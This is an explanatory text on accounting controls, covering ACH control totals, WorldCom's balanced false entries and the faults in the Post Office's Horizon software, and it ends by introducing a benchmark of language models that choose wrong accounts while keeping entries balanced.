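A sum does not depend on the order of the records, so a company can rearrange them and still check them against the same total. Punched-card departments sorted the same cards by employee, department or due date, and Van Ness requires every later report to balance to the original total. A check that depended on order would fail after each sort even when nothing was wrong.

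The sums also don't link amounts to payees, so they don't protect the bakery against swapped amounts. The amounts go into one sum and the routing numbers into another, so no total connects $1,840.00 with Ridge Flour's bank. MACHA, an American payments association, prints a specimen payroll listing with credits of $3,454.55 to Paul Larsen and $5,658.88 to Earl Schaffer, for a batch total of $9,113.43. If the two men received each other's pay, the listing would show the same total and the same count of 2.

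A different total would catch some of these swaps. If the software multiplied each amount by its routing number and added the products, exchanging the amounts of Ridge Flour and Marlow Dairy would change the result by

(1,840.00 − 967.80) × (43,102,056 − 41,000,723)

or about 1.8 billion. It would still miss a swap between two payees at the same bank, because the second bracket would be zero. The ACH control records contain no total of this kind.

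Compensating errors also leave the sums unchanged, as when Ridge Flour receives $360 too little and Osgood Repairs $360 too much. Different sets of correct changes can have the same totals too. In one week of Van Ness's payroll example, the company's staff increases by two and the sum of all hourly rates by $4.00. The company could have hired two people at $2.00 an hour, hired one at $2.50 and one at $1.50, or hired ten people and lost eight. Because the control totals are the same in each case, Van Ness also has the payroll department compare every change on the printed list with the original document, specifically to catch compensating errors.

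### Fields outside every total

None of the totals includes the account number or the payee's name. If a clerk types Osgood's account number as 31469027, the totals still match, and if another customer of Osgood's bank owns that account, the $480 goes to that customer. The totals give some protection against entering a credit as a debit, because that would change both dollar totals.

On 2 November 2023, The Clearing House sent banks some payment instructions with account numbers and names masked. PaymentsJournal's *Deposit Delays Blamed on Manual Error* (2023) quotes the company as blaming a manual error, and the Federal Reserve as saying that the entries had "valid Nacha syntax". The problem affected less than 1% of the day's ACH volume, according to PYMNTS's *The Clearing House Says Processing Error Impacted Less Than 1%* (2023). Neither article mentions the control totals, but masking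 names and account numbers would not have changed them.

The banks could not process the payments immediately because they could not tell whose money it was. Fortune's *‘Small percentage’ of bank deposits have been delayed by a glitch* (2023) reports that some deposits were still stalled four days later. The error was at least obvious, because a masked number does not match any account.

Account numbers can also be totaled. An IBM manual for its 1130 computer suggests doing this for billing. The company adds up the account numbers of all customers due for a bill, and the computer adds them up again as it prints, to check that it has left nobody out. In a payment file, such a total would expose the change to Osgood's account number. It would miss an exchange of two payees' account numbers, just as the credit total misses exchanged amounts.

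### When and from what to calculate the total

A total protects a processing step only if somebody calculates it before that step. When a batch of documents arrives with no adding machine tape, Van Ness recommends that the operators add up the punched cards as early as they can and use that figure from then on. This total protects the sorting and all later runs, but not the punching, because it already includes any wrong amount on a card.

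The total must also come from a different source than the records it checks. Payment software usually fails this condition. Infor's *NACHA ACH File Output Format* describes an accounting program that writes the payment lines, calculates the entry hash, and adds up the same payments to get the dollar total in the 8 line. If the bakery used a program like this and a fault made it skip Osgood Repairs, the total would leave out that payment too and still match the file.

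| | Bills the owner approved | Payment lines in the file | Control record in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Credits | 5,598.55 | 5,118.55 | 5,118.55 |
| Entry hash | not calculated | 136,203,195 | 136,203,195 |

The bank finds no difference between the last two columns because the payment disappeared before the program wrote the control record, so the program added up only the remaining payments. In the earlier table, the same payment disappeared after the program had written the control record, which changed all three totals. The bank would also find no difference if the program had the wrong amount for Tern Packaging, or if an AI agent prepared the file and reported its own count of the payments.

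The control record can still catch errors introduced afterwards. If the upload cuts off part of the file, or the bank's software misreads a line, the totals will probably not match. The record's purpose is limited, however. According to Amegy Bank's *General import requirements for NACHA files*, the bank's import program checks the count and the hash to make sure that the file is valid, but does not save the control record to the database.

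The bakery's owner can get an independent total by adding up the approved bills on a calculator before she runs the program. When the bank's screen shows $5,118.55 instead of $5,598.55, she knows something is wrong. This works only if she adds up the bills themselves, because Osgood will probably also be missing from the list of payments on the program's screen.

Sending the total separately is a partial remedy. The University of California's central office requires each campus to follow certain data files with an emailed report of record counts and total debits and credits, due within four hours, according to *Campus Control Totals for CFS File Submissions*. The office can then tell if a file arrives incomplete or if somebody has changed an amount on the way. However, a campus may automate the report, and if the same program extracts the data and writes the report, an extraction error will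 be in both.

Some figures have no earlier total to check against. Nobody knows a company's total gross pay until a machine has multiplied each employee's hours by the hourly rate. Van Ness has operators run the cards through the calculator again with a differently wired control panel, the board that sets up the machine for a job. IBM's 1961 manual suggests reversing the two factors in the second calculation. Either method can catch a fault in the machine or the wiring, but neither can catch wrong hours or rates on the cards, because both calculations read the same cards.

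Control totals also give little protection against deliberate changes, because anyone who can edit the file can recalculate the totals. The field list in *ACH File Record Types* includes an optional message authentication code in the 8 line. The sender calculates it from the data with a secret key, so an outsider who changes the data cannot produce a matching one. But if the bakery's own program leaves out Osgood Repairs, it will calculate a correct code for the three remaining payments.

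## WorldCom: balanced books and an error of principle

Like control totals, a trial balance gives little protection against deliberate false entries. In 2001 and early 2002, executives at WorldCom, an American telephone company, had accountants record billions of dollars of running costs as assets. This is an error of principle when a bookkeeper does it by mistake, but at WorldCom it was fraud. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers joined the company's board after the fraud was discovered and formed a special committee to investigate. In *Report of Investigation* (2003), they attributed more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries from 1999 to 2002 to "knowing misconduct directed by a few senior executives".

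### Line costs, expenses and assets

Line costs are the fees a telephone company pays other companies to carry calls and data over their networks. When a WorldCom customer in Chicago called Paris, the call might start on a local company's line, cross WorldCom's own network and end on a French company's line, and WorldCom had to pay both of the other companies. Line costs made up about half of WorldCom's expenses. Managers and investors tracked them as a percentage of revenue, and a lower percentage meant a better result.

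An expense is a cost that a business uses up in the current period, such as a month's rent. An asset is something it will go on using, such as the stationery shop's till. The business deducts an expense from its revenue at once, but deducts the cost of a long-lasting asset in yearly portions, called depreciation, while the asset is in use. To capitalise a cost is to record it as an asset. WorldCom's line costs were fees for carrying phone calls, which had no further use once the calls were made, so American accounting rules required the company to treat them as an expense immediately.

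Suppose a small telephone company starts with $1,000 from its owners and buys equipment for $800. In its first quarter it earns $1,000 and pays $520 in line costs and $500 in other expenses. At the end of the quarter, somebody debits Equipment $100 and credits Line costs $100.

| Account | Debit before | Credit before | Debit after | Credit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 180 | | 180 | |
| Equipment | 800 | | 900 | |
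| Line costs | 520 | | 420 | |
| Other expenses | 500 | | 500 | |
| Capital | | 1,000 | | 1,000 |
| Revenue | | 1,000 | | 1,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Ignoring wear on the equipment, the company lost $20 (1,000 − 520 − 500 = −20). After the entry, its books show a profit of $80 and line costs of 42% of revenue instead of 52%. The error vector has +100 for Equipment and −100 for Line costs, so it sums to zero. The trial balance adds up every account, but the profit calculation uses only revenue and expenses. Moving any amount from an expense to an asset therefore raises profit by that amount and leaves the trial balance's two totals equal.

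As with the shop's till, the bank statement would not reveal the false entry, because the company really did pay out the $520.

The extra profit comes out of later years' profits. If the company depreciates the false $100 of equipment over five years, it deducts $5 in each of the next 20 quarters, and total profit over the period is unchanged. The Congressional Research Service's *WorldCom* notes that the real entries would likewise have reduced the company's profits in later years. To report 42% again next quarter, the company also has to capitalise another $100, while already deducting $5 for the first.

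### What WorldCom's executives did first

In 1999 and 2000 WorldCom's finance executives lowered reported line costs in a different way, also with balanced entries. A telephone company uses other companies' lines before their bills arrive, so it records an estimate of the bill as an expense and as a liability, called an accrual. If it accrues $100 million and later finds that the bills will come to $92 million, it should debit the liability and credit line costs by $8 million, which is called releasing the accrual.

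WorldCom's executives ordered releases without establishing that the money was spare, and took some of the money from accruals set up for other purposes, such as taxes. The improper releases totaled about $3.3 billion between the second quarter of 1999 and the end of 2000. For one release of $239 million, the only supporting document on file was a Post-it note with the amount written on it.

By the end of 2000, WorldCom had little left in its accruals to release. The SEC, the US securities regulator, said in its complaint against the company's controller, David Myers, that senior managers thought the risk of discovery was too great to draw the accruals down any further.

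### Five quarters of capitalised line costs

A manager in the accounting department had suggested in July 2000 that WorldCom treat the cost of unused network capacity as an asset until the capacity earned revenue. Myers and Buddy Yates, the director of general accounting, rejected this as contrary to accounting rules. "I can't see a logical path for capitalizing excess capacity," Yates wrote.

WorldCom had signed long leases for capacity that customers turned out not to need, and its line costs were rising towards half of revenue. The chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, and the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, pressed managers to lower the ratio of line costs to revenue. On 17 April 2001, a senior operations manager told colleagues that his team had not found a way to do it. Nine days later, WorldCom announced a ratio of 42% for the first quarter.

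Beresford and colleagues trace the improvement to an entry that an accounting manager had made on 20 April.

| Account | Debit ($ million) | Credit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Other long-term assets | 629 | |
| Construction in progress | 142 | |
| Line costs | | 771 |

The accountants described the $629 million as only parked there. Within days they moved $402 million to construction in progress, the account for unfinished building projects, and removed the other $227 million by releasing a liability for an ocean cable. The committee found no justification for that release. The entries left $544 million of capitalised line costs, with debits equal to credits.

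They did much the same in each of the next four quarters. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Quarter | Line costs capitalised | Other improper reductions | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2001 | 544 | 227 | 771 |
| Second quarter 2001 | 560 | 50 | 610 |
| Third quarter 2001 | 743 | 0 | 743 |
| Fourth quarter 2001 | 841 | 100 | 941 |
| First quarter 2002 | 818 | 0 | 818 |
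| Total | 3,506 | 377 | 3,883 |

In the second quarter of 2001, WorldCom moved $50 million from line costs to selling and administrative costs. Both are expenses, so profit did not change, but the line cost ratio improved.

Capitalising line costs turned a loss into a profit in three of the five quarters. In the second quarter of 2001, for example, WorldCom reported a pre-tax profit of $159 million instead of a loss of $401 million. According to the SEC's complaint against the company, WorldCom reported line costs of $14.739 billion and a pre-tax profit of $2.393 billion for the whole of 2001, when its line costs were about $17.794 billion and it had lost about $662 million.

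Employees told the committee that Sullivan decided the amounts. Myers and Yates passed on the instructions, and staff in general accounting made the entries, usually days before WorldCom announced its results. The committee could not interview Sullivan, Myers or Yates, so this account relies on emails, accounting records and other employees.

Almost nothing supported the figures. In October 2001, after the third quarter had ended, Myers gave the head of capital reporting a Post-it note with an instruction to assume $742 million for that quarter. The board later asked Sullivan to justify the accounting, and he wrote two pages arguing that the company should not have to recognise the cost of capacity until that capacity earned revenue. He did not explain how he had calculated the amounts, or why some of the costs had gone into accounts for furniture and fixtures. Beresford and colleagues observe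 that the only consistent result of the entries was a ratio of 42%.

### Keeping the other records in line

Balanced entries in the main ledger were not enough, because other departments kept records that were supposed to agree with it. WorldCom normally approved and tracked capital spending with an authorisation for expenditure form. The capitalised line costs had no such forms, so property accounting staff had to create matching assets by hand in their own database. In August 2001, shortly before outside auditors were due to test construction in progress, the director of property accounting moved the first quarter's $544 million out of that account by creating ten assets of $54.4 million each. They were labelled "SS Capacity", which employees said stood for Scott Sullivan.

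Line costs were also now well below budget, and anyone comparing the two would have asked why, so in September 2001 the budget department was ordered to cut the year's line cost budget retroactively by $2.7 billion. The capital reporting group kept two versions of its monthly spending report and widely circulated only the one without the false assets.

Several employees understood what was happening, but none of them reported it to the board. By the fourth quarter some were refusing to make the entries or adjust their reports, and others did the work while looking for new jobs.

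### How internal audit found the entries

WorldCom's internal auditors came close to finding the misclassified line costs in December 2001. A chart they received showed nine months of capital spending by "Corporate" at $2.3 billion, compared with $2.9 billion for the group that ran the entire network. An audit manager, Glyn Smith, asked what the corporate projects were. The committee that later investigated could not establish what answer he received, but the chart in the final audit report showed only $174 million for Corporate, with a footnote listing line costs among the items left out. The auditors were examining how the company managed its spending, not whether its financial statements were right.

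In May 2002 the internal auditors returned to capital spending and asked the head of capital reporting why several internal reports gave different figures. He said part of the difference came from "prepaid capacity" entries of about $800 million a quarter. Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit, told Sullivan that her team was trying to explain a $3 billion gap between the cash paid out for capital spending and the cost recorded on an accrual basis. Sullivan said the prepaid capacity was capitalised line costs and asked her to postpone the audit, but she continued it.

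Gene Morse, another audit manager, then searched the computerised journal and quickly found an entry because it was very large and in round dollars. On 17 June Cooper and Smith questioned the accountant who had made it. She said she did not know what it was for and that Yates or Myers would have the support. Yates sent them to Myers, who admitted he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any. He added that it had been hard to stop once they had started.

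The entries had been in the ledger all along. The auditors found that they were false by comparing capital spending reports, looking at cash, and asking for documents that did not exist. These checks tested whether the company had bought anything, which balanced debits and credits cannot show. KPMG, the company's new outside auditor, agreed that the accounting was wrong. On 25 June, WorldCom (2002) announced that an internal audit had found $3.852 billion of improper transfers from line costs to capital accounts, and the SEC sued the next day.

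Sullivan's explanations might have held up longer if fewer people had needed the figures for their work. Robert Pierson, a director in operations, was trying to set spending targets when he noticed that the internal and published figures differed. When another project gave him access to the accounting system, he found the entries in about ten minutes.

### Why the outside auditor missed them

Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor during the fraud, never had access to the computerised ledger. Myers refused its requests, and Andersen apparently never complained to the board's audit committee. Andersen asked managers for lists of large entries made after the end of the quarter, but its working papers contain no such lists.

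Andersen tested capital spending by checking a sample of projects and their paperwork. An employee recalled Myers saying that the auditors had missed the false assets because they reviewed authorisation forms, and these assets had none. An auditor who starts from the forms can check that approved projects are recorded properly, but has to start from the ledger and look for the matching form to find an asset that nobody approved.

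Andersen also relied on finding unusual changes from one period to the next, partly with software. The executives had chosen the amounts so that the line cost ratio would stay at 42%. Prices in the industry were collapsing, so a steady ratio was itself suspicious, but Andersen took it as reassurance. Andersen's own papers contained a discrepancy. They put transfers out of construction in progress at $2.7 billion for the first nine months of 2001, while a schedule from WorldCom gave $5.6 billion. Beresford and colleagues found no sign that anyone followed up the discrepancy, though they could not confirm that the capitalised line costs explained it.

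### Errors that auditors find in ordinary accounts

WorldCom's executives were trying to avoid detection, so the case doesn't show how often honest clerks make balanced mistakes. Researchers have studied more ordinary errors by asking auditors what they found and how. Austen, Eilifsen and Messier (2003), in *Auditor Detected Misstatements and the Effect of Information Technology*, asked six audit firms in Norway to choose representative audits of 1997 accounts. Of the 63 audits reported, 58 had misstatements, 717 in total. These included 115 reclassifications, which move an amount from one account to another.

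The auditors described up to five of the largest misstatements in each audit, 240 in all, and reported which procedure first exposed each one. The table compares the results with the group totals from an earlier study by Wright and Ashton, who used audits from 1984 and 1985.

| Procedure | Norway, 1997 | Wright and Ashton |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing figures with other periods or with expected values | 8% | |
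| Asking the company's staff | 14% | |
| Looking for errors like last year's | 7% | |
| *Total for these three* | 29% | 50% |
| Examining reconciliations and the make-up of balances | 41% | |
| Checking arithmetic | 9% | |
| Comparing entries with documents | 12% | |
| *Total for these three* | 62% | 48% |
| Asking outsiders to confirm balances | 5% | not given |
| Watching stock being counted | 3% | not given |

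In both studies, auditors found many errors by asking questions or noticing an odd figure, as Cooper's team did. The Norwegian auditors relied more on detailed checking. Most of those who chose not to rely on a client's computer controls said checking the records directly was more effective or more efficient. The difference may also reflect the number of firms involved, since the earlier studies typically drew on a single audit firm and the Norwegian study drew on six.

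Checking arithmetic, the procedure closest to adding up a trial balance, found only 9% of the Norwegian errors. All 58 companies had at least partly computerised accounts. The most common causes were missing or badly designed controls, controls that staff applied wrongly, poor selection, training or supervision of accounting staff, and too much work.

### Are most surviving errors balanced?

The 240 large misstatements affected 481 accounts. One affected three accounts and the others two each, as balanced errors would. Companies left about a third of the misstatements uncorrected with their auditors' agreement. The uncorrected ones averaged $136,900 and the corrected ones $280,500. So some balanced errors do reach published accounts, though the uncorrected ones were mostly too small for the auditors to insist on correcting them.

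Most material errors in published accounts are probably balanced, but this is almost true by definition. Readers would notice a published balance sheet whose two sides differ, so a bookkeeper who cannot find a one-sided slip has to put in a plug before the accounts go out. The slip and the plug together make a balanced error. The way researchers collect the data has a similar effect, because an auditor normally describes an error by the entry that would correct it, and that entry has to balance.

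The figures therefore cannot show how often people make each kind of mistake. Suppose clerks make 100 errors in a year, 70 that would unbalance the ledger and 30 that would not. Accounting software rejects most of the 70, and bookkeepers find the rest when the trial balance fails. Auditors then find 15 of the 30 balanced errors. A researcher who surveys the auditors will count 15 balanced errors and no unbalanced ones, although clerks made more than twice as many unbalanced errors.

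The survey would also miss the 15 balanced errors that the auditors did not find. In *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*, Caster, Massey and Wright point out that such studies assume that the errors auditors detect accurately reflect all the significant errors present. Austen and colleagues accept that undiscovered errors may differ. The difference can be large. A survey of Andersen's 2001 audit of WorldCom would have left out the $2.688 billion of line costs capitalised that year, because Andersen had found none of it.

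Counting restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published, doesn't solve this. A restatement happens only if somebody finds an error that the auditors missed or accepted, and it may correct a fraud or an honest mistake. The amount restated also depends on how hard people look. WorldCom first announced $3.852 billion in June 2002. By August it had found $7.182 billion of irregularities, and in March 2003 Beresford and colleagues put the improper amounts in its income statements at $9.250 billion.

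## Post Office Horizon: when the software caused the shortfall

In British post offices, faulty software called Horizon put false figures into branch accounts, whereas at WorldCom executives had put false entries into software that worked. The Post Office demanded the missing money from the people who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them. In 2019 the High Court examined Horizon in a claim by 555 people against the Post Office. *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) gives the judge's findings, and the *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) explains the faults one by one.

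### How a branch balanced its accounts

The Post Office is a state-owned company with more than 11,000 branches, according to High Court (2019). Subpostmasters run most of them under contract, often with a shop on the same premises. From about 2000 they kept their branch accounts in Horizon, which ICL, now part of Fujitsu, designed and ran.

Horizon accepted only balanced entries. If a customer bought a book of stamps for £8.40 in cash, Horizon raised the branch's cash by £8.40 and lowered its stock by the same amount. From these entries it calculated how much cash the branch should have:

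expected cash = cash at the start + cash received − cash paid out

Every four or five weeks the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock and compared them with Horizon's figures. If the count was lower, the subpostmaster had to pay the difference at once or ask for time to pay. Otherwise the branch could not start its next trading period.

Subpostmasters could not dispute a figure on screen. Torstein Godeseth, Fujitsu's chief architect for the system, testified that the Post Office had decided against a dispute button. A subpostmaster had to accept the figure and then telephone the helpline. His evidence is in the copy of the main judgment published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026).

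### Callendar Square, 2005

On 14 September 2005, staff at the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, Scotland, found that transactions they had entered were missing from the screen. At that time Horizon kept a copy of the branch's data on every counter, and messaging software called Riposte sent each new transaction from one counter to the others. A fault in Riposte sometimes stopped the copying, so a transaction remained on the counter where it was entered but did not appear on the others.

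One employee noticed that a colleague's transaction was missing and entered it again. Staff also re-entered several giro deposits, which are customers' payments into bank accounts. When the copying resumed, both versions appeared. Cash transfers between the branch's tills were also duplicated.

A call to Fujitsu's helpdesk the following month concerned one such transfer, of £2,490. A postmaster had moved the money from counter 7 to counter 2 and accepted it there, but counter 2 did not show it. If she had accepted it again, Horizon would eventually have shown £2,490 leaving counter 7 and £4,980 arriving at counter 2, and the branch would have appeared to be £2,490 short.

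A transfer recorded as sent once but received twice unbalances the books, so Horizon can catch it by comparing receipts with payments. A giro deposit entered twice produces two balanced entries, so that comparison misses it. The cash count shows a shortfall, and the bank that received the deposit can show that the customer paid it in only once.

The Callendar Square subpostmaster reported the problem himself, according to Fujitsu's *Callendar Square / Falkirk* (2019). *First Witness statement of Torstein Olav Godeseth* adds that the subpostmaster could see a transfer on some terminals but not on another. A warning also appeared while he was balancing the accounts. The Post Office's helpline told him to carry on, and the branch ended up £6,414.46 short.

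His area manager traced £3,489.69 of this to transfers and £2,870 to giro deposits, and could not explain another £54.52. The three amounts add up to 25p less than the shortage. Horizon's support centre agreed that there had been a "navigation problem", said it was fixed and closed the call. The team that ran the Post Office's suspense account was willing to wait for the bank's records of the deposits, but refused to hold the money for the transfers. The manager telephoned three departments and was still left with a shortage that none of them would take on.

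In January 2006 the branch reported a loss of about £43,000, which then disappeared. Support staff told the subpostmaster they could find no problem. A month later Anne Chambers, a Fujitsu engineer, wrote in an email that the fault had "been around for years" and affected a number of branches most weeks. Fujitsu's monitoring detected the fault as a burst of error messages from the affected counter, but Chambers wrote that the monitoring staff took several hours to notice, "by which time the damage may have been done".

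Chambers later listed 30 affected branches, 19 of which had mismatches in their accounts, and noted that the list covered most, but not all, of the branches that had come to her team's attention. In January 2019 the Post Office's solicitors wrote that the problem was known to have affected only one branch.

### The receipts and payments mismatch, 2010

In 2010 the Post Office moved to an online version of Horizon, which kept branch data on a central database. A new fault hid real discrepancies. For example, a branch might be £109 out, the size of a discrepancy that one subpostmaster reported to Fujitsu that September.

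| What the subpostmaster does | Discrepancy on the branch's screen | Discrepancy in the central accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the cash and starts to close the period | £109 | £109 |
| Presses "cancel" when Horizon offers to move the £109 to the branch's suspense account | £0 | £109 |
| Closes the period without logging out first | £0 | £109 |

The branch appeared to balance, so its subpostmaster had no reason to suspect that they might owe or be due £109. The judge noted that this broke the principle of double entry, because Horizon had cleared the discrepancy in one place but not in the other.

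A check caught the mismatch and produced an error code that only Fujitsu saw. The branch got no message when it printed its final balance. Notes of a meeting that year put the damage at about 40 branches and £20,000, but later counts came to about 60 branches. The fault had begun in May, and the Post Office asked why Fujitsu had taken so long to act.

Those at the meeting considered three remedies. Fujitsu could write the discrepancy back into each branch's accounts, which might lead to accusations of tampering. The Post Office could recover or refund the money from the central accounts, although the branch's own records showed nothing owing. Or it could write off the £20,000. They recommended the second remedy, and the Post Office adopted it. In their notes, they listed the risks that branches might lose confidence in Horizon and that the news might affect court cases in which subpostmasters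 were challenging its data. The judge called the notes "a most disturbing document".

### Dalmellington, 2015

The third fault affected subpostmasters who ran a main branch and a part-time service, such as a van or a counter in a village hall. To send cash to the part-time service, the subpostmaster put it in a barcoded pouch, recorded it leaving the main branch and scanned it on arrival.

In October 2015 the subpostmaster at Dalmellington, also in Scotland, sent £8,000 in this way. Horizon had earlier logged her out without properly closing a process, so after she accepted the delivery the screen stayed open and the Enter key still worked. Each time she pressed it, Horizon printed another receipt and recorded the whole delivery again, until it had recorded the £8,000 four times.

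| | One delivery recorded | Four recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Cash recorded as leaving the main branch | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| Cash recorded as arriving | £8,000 | £32,000 |
| Does each entry balance? | yes | yes |
| Cash in the pouch | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| Shortfall | £0 | £24,000 |

The table follows the main judgment in treating the £32,000 as money arriving at a branch. The technical appendix instead describes it as leaving the main branch, but Fujitsu's description of a delivery screen that repeats its last step fits arrivals better.

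Horizon's receipts and payments check passed. Godeseth testified that the check could not catch this fault because the records looked as if a user had repeated the same action several times. Like the stationery shop's duplicated invoice, the extra entries left the totals equal. The physical count revealed the £24,000 shortfall, and this subpostmaster could explain it because she had both sent and received the cash. The Post Office corrected her account a few weeks later.

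Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 possible cases in 88 branches since 2010. The search was possible because no pouch should arrive twice, so a repeated barcode is suspicious. Horizon could have checked for repeats when the subpostmaster pressed Enter. This would have produced some false alarms, because a small batch of pouches had been printed with duplicate barcodes. The Post Office or the subpostmaster had corrected 108 of the 112 cases at the time. The Post Office attributed two of the other four, for £25,000 and £2,500, to pouches with identical barcodes.

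The corrections show that comparing the cash sent with the cash received often worked. But for five years staff corrected the amounts one branch at a time, and nobody found the software fault that had caused the discrepancies.

### One shortfall, several causes

A shortfall is the difference between two figures, and either can be wrong. Suppose a branch starts with £10,000 and receives a delivery of £1,000.

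| What happens next | Horizon expects | Cash in the branch | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £11,000 | £11,000 | £0 |
| Somebody steals £1,000 | £11,000 | £10,000 | £1,000 |
| A clerk gives a customer £1,000 too much | £11,000 | £10,000 | £1,000 |
| Horizon records the delivery twice | £12,000 | £11,000 | £1,000 |

The comparison detects that something is wrong in the last three rows but gives the same result for each, so finding out who or what is responsible takes a third record. The cash centre's note of what it sent could separate the last row from the other two. Telling theft from a clerk's mistake would take other evidence, such as the customer's bank statement.

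Subpostmasters had few such records and could not see the audit extracts, which Fujitsu held. The Post Office could get the extracts, but it usually started by assuming that Horizon was right and the branch was wrong.

Engineers at Fujitsu sometimes made the same assumption. In November 2007 Horizon recorded a sale of $1,000 in foreign currency without recording the payment for it. Fujitsu inserted an entry into the branch's accounts to cancel this, and afterwards the branch was $1,000 short. Chambers wrote that this "appears to be a genuine loss at the branch". The judge found that conclusion "insupportable", and Godeseth accepted that the correction had probably caused the loss.

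About 30 of Fujitsu's support staff could insert transactions into branch accounts in the online version of Horizon. Witnesses first told the court that in the older version, a server number would have shown that an entry came from outside the branch, but they had to correct this before the trial. A subpostmaster who saw an unfamiliar entry could not rely on the record to show who had made it.

### The Post Office's defences

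The Post Office argued that Horizon was robust and extremely unlikely to cause shortfalls, which it blamed on carelessness, fault or crime by subpostmasters. Its expert witness, Robert Worden, pointed to safeguards such as balanced entries, comparisons with the records of banks and other clients, and corrections by Post Office staff. He also reasoned that a software error would affect so many branches, so often, that the Post Office would soon notice it.

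Fraser rejected this as supposition. The Callendar Square fault had lasted for years, and many faults needed an unusual combination of events, such as a connection failing at a particular moment. The Dalmellington cases support his view. After the first year, 47 occurred in five years, in a system that handled about 6 million transactions a day.

Worden's account of double entry has a similar weakness. He stressed that a trial balance immediately exposes a mistake in one column, but software that repeats a whole transaction repeats both sides, so the totals still agree.

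The Post Office also described the effects of Dalmellington and several other faults as "transient", because staff had corrected the accounts. The judge accepted that, on the evidence he had, no subpostmaster had ended up paying for the Dalmellington fault. He still held that the fault had a lasting impact, since correcting the accounts later did not change what it had done. Because the corrections came from outside Horizon, they were weak evidence that Horizon itself was reliable.

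The Post Office had not told subpostmasters about the Callendar Square or Dalmellington faults, and it said in court that doing so would have been unnecessary and inappropriate. The judge called its reasons "simply extraordinary". Worden had counted subpostmasters' vigilance as one of the safeguards, but they could not watch for faults nobody had told them about. Godeseth said the Post Office had decided not to tell them about the 2010 fault, and that there had been a fear that they might exploit it.

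The Post Office also argued that subpostmasters agreed to the figures when they accepted their accounts at the end of a period. The judge had rejected this in an earlier trial about their contracts. The evidence that Horizon had no dispute button supported his ruling, because subpostmasters had to accept the figures to continue trading.

Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) reviews 29 entries, some of which had no effect on branch accounts. One came from communication failures outside Horizon. According to Post Office Scandal's *Current Post Office Horizon IT issues* (2023), Fraser found Horizon "not remotely robust" from 2000 to 2010, slightly more robust but still with many faults until 2017, and far more robust after that. Even the claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, agreed that the version in use in 2019 was relatively robust.

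### The presumption that the computer was right

Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not. For a subpostmaster, most of the evidence of a malfunction was in Fujitsu's fault logs. At one stage in the group litigation, the Post Office claimed that such logs were irrelevant.

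Fujitsu's witnesses kept using the language of the repealed rule, declaring in statements years apart that "at all material times the computer was operating properly", or that any fault had not affected the information. Andy Dunks, who extracted audit data at Fujitsu, signed a version of this wording for the 2019 trial and then told the court that gaps and duplicates in the data were not his concern. The judge concluded that he had signed standard wording without knowing whether it was true, and called the passage "meaningless assertion".

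In 2010 the Post Office was prosecuting Seema Misra, who had run the West Byfleet branch in Surrey, and evidence in the case relied on similar reasoning. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, wrote in an email that the Callendar Square fault was not relevant to her branch because the branch had reported no mismatch, Fujitsu's logs for it showed no such events, and an update had fixed the fault in March 2006, before the period her transaction logs covered.

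Each point was weaker than it looked. Fraser later found that the effects had continued until 2010. Chambers's notes also record that one of the reports Fujitsu used to find mismatches stopped receiving data in September 2005, and that she could not remember how her team had learned of mismatches after that. A lack of reported mismatches is evidence that a branch's accounts are correct only if somebody knows that the reports still work.

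An accurate log can also record a false debt. In late 2010 Horizon failed to delete some temporary data from suspense accounts, and a year later it added the old amounts to new accounts. One branch appeared to owe £9,799.88, and another appeared to have gained £3,100. When subpostmasters cleared these amounts, the audit log correctly recorded that they did. The two branches with the largest discrepancies complained, and the Post Office wrote off the amounts without asking Fujitsu to investigate. The fault returned the following year.

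In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. A stricter rule would help defendants only if it led to disclosure of known faults, because Fujitsu's standard statements would have met the old requirement on paper.

### Prosecutions, appeals and redress

The Post Office prosecuted people itself for theft, fraud and false accounting, and hundreds were convicted. Some had declared cash they did not have, because their branch could not start the next period until the figures agreed.

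The group claim ended in December 2019 with a settlement of about £58 million, most of which went on legal and funding costs. In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (Holroyde, 2021), the Court of Appeal then considered the appeals of 42 people convicted in Post Office prosecutions and quashed 39 of the convictions. Those 39 prosecutions had depended on Horizon's data, with no independent evidence that any money was missing. In the other three, the court found that Horizon's reliability had not been essential to the prosecution. That November the court heard nine more appeals and allowed seven at once (*Approved Judgement between Roger Allen and Others and Post Office Limited*, 2021).

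Individual appeals were slow, and some of those convicted had died or did not want to return to court. In May 2024 Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met certain conditions, and Scotland passed its own law. By mid-2025 the government and the Post Office had paid more than £1 billion in compensation.

The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025, covering the effects on subpostmasters and their families, and the compensation schemes. Williams found that Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could produce errors, yet the company maintained that the system's data was always accurate. He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the false shortfalls. He criticised delays in compensation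 and left responsibility for the wider failures to a later volume.

Compensation now depends on finding records of shortfalls that may be more than 20 years old. *Horizon Shortfall Scheme* (2025), a government guidance page, reports that Gary Hickinbottom, the scheme's independent senior lawyer, is reviewing how the Post Office and the Department for Business and Trade treat claims with no evidence of a shortfall.

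## Language models that write balanced entries to the wrong accounts

Horizon posted every stamp sale to the same two accounts, which its programmers had chosen in advance. A language model that keeps books has to choose the accounts for each transaction, and it can choose the wrong ones and still write an entry that balances. In *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026), the models tested almost always got the amounts right but got the most important account right only a little more than half the time.

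### Choosing among 569 accounts

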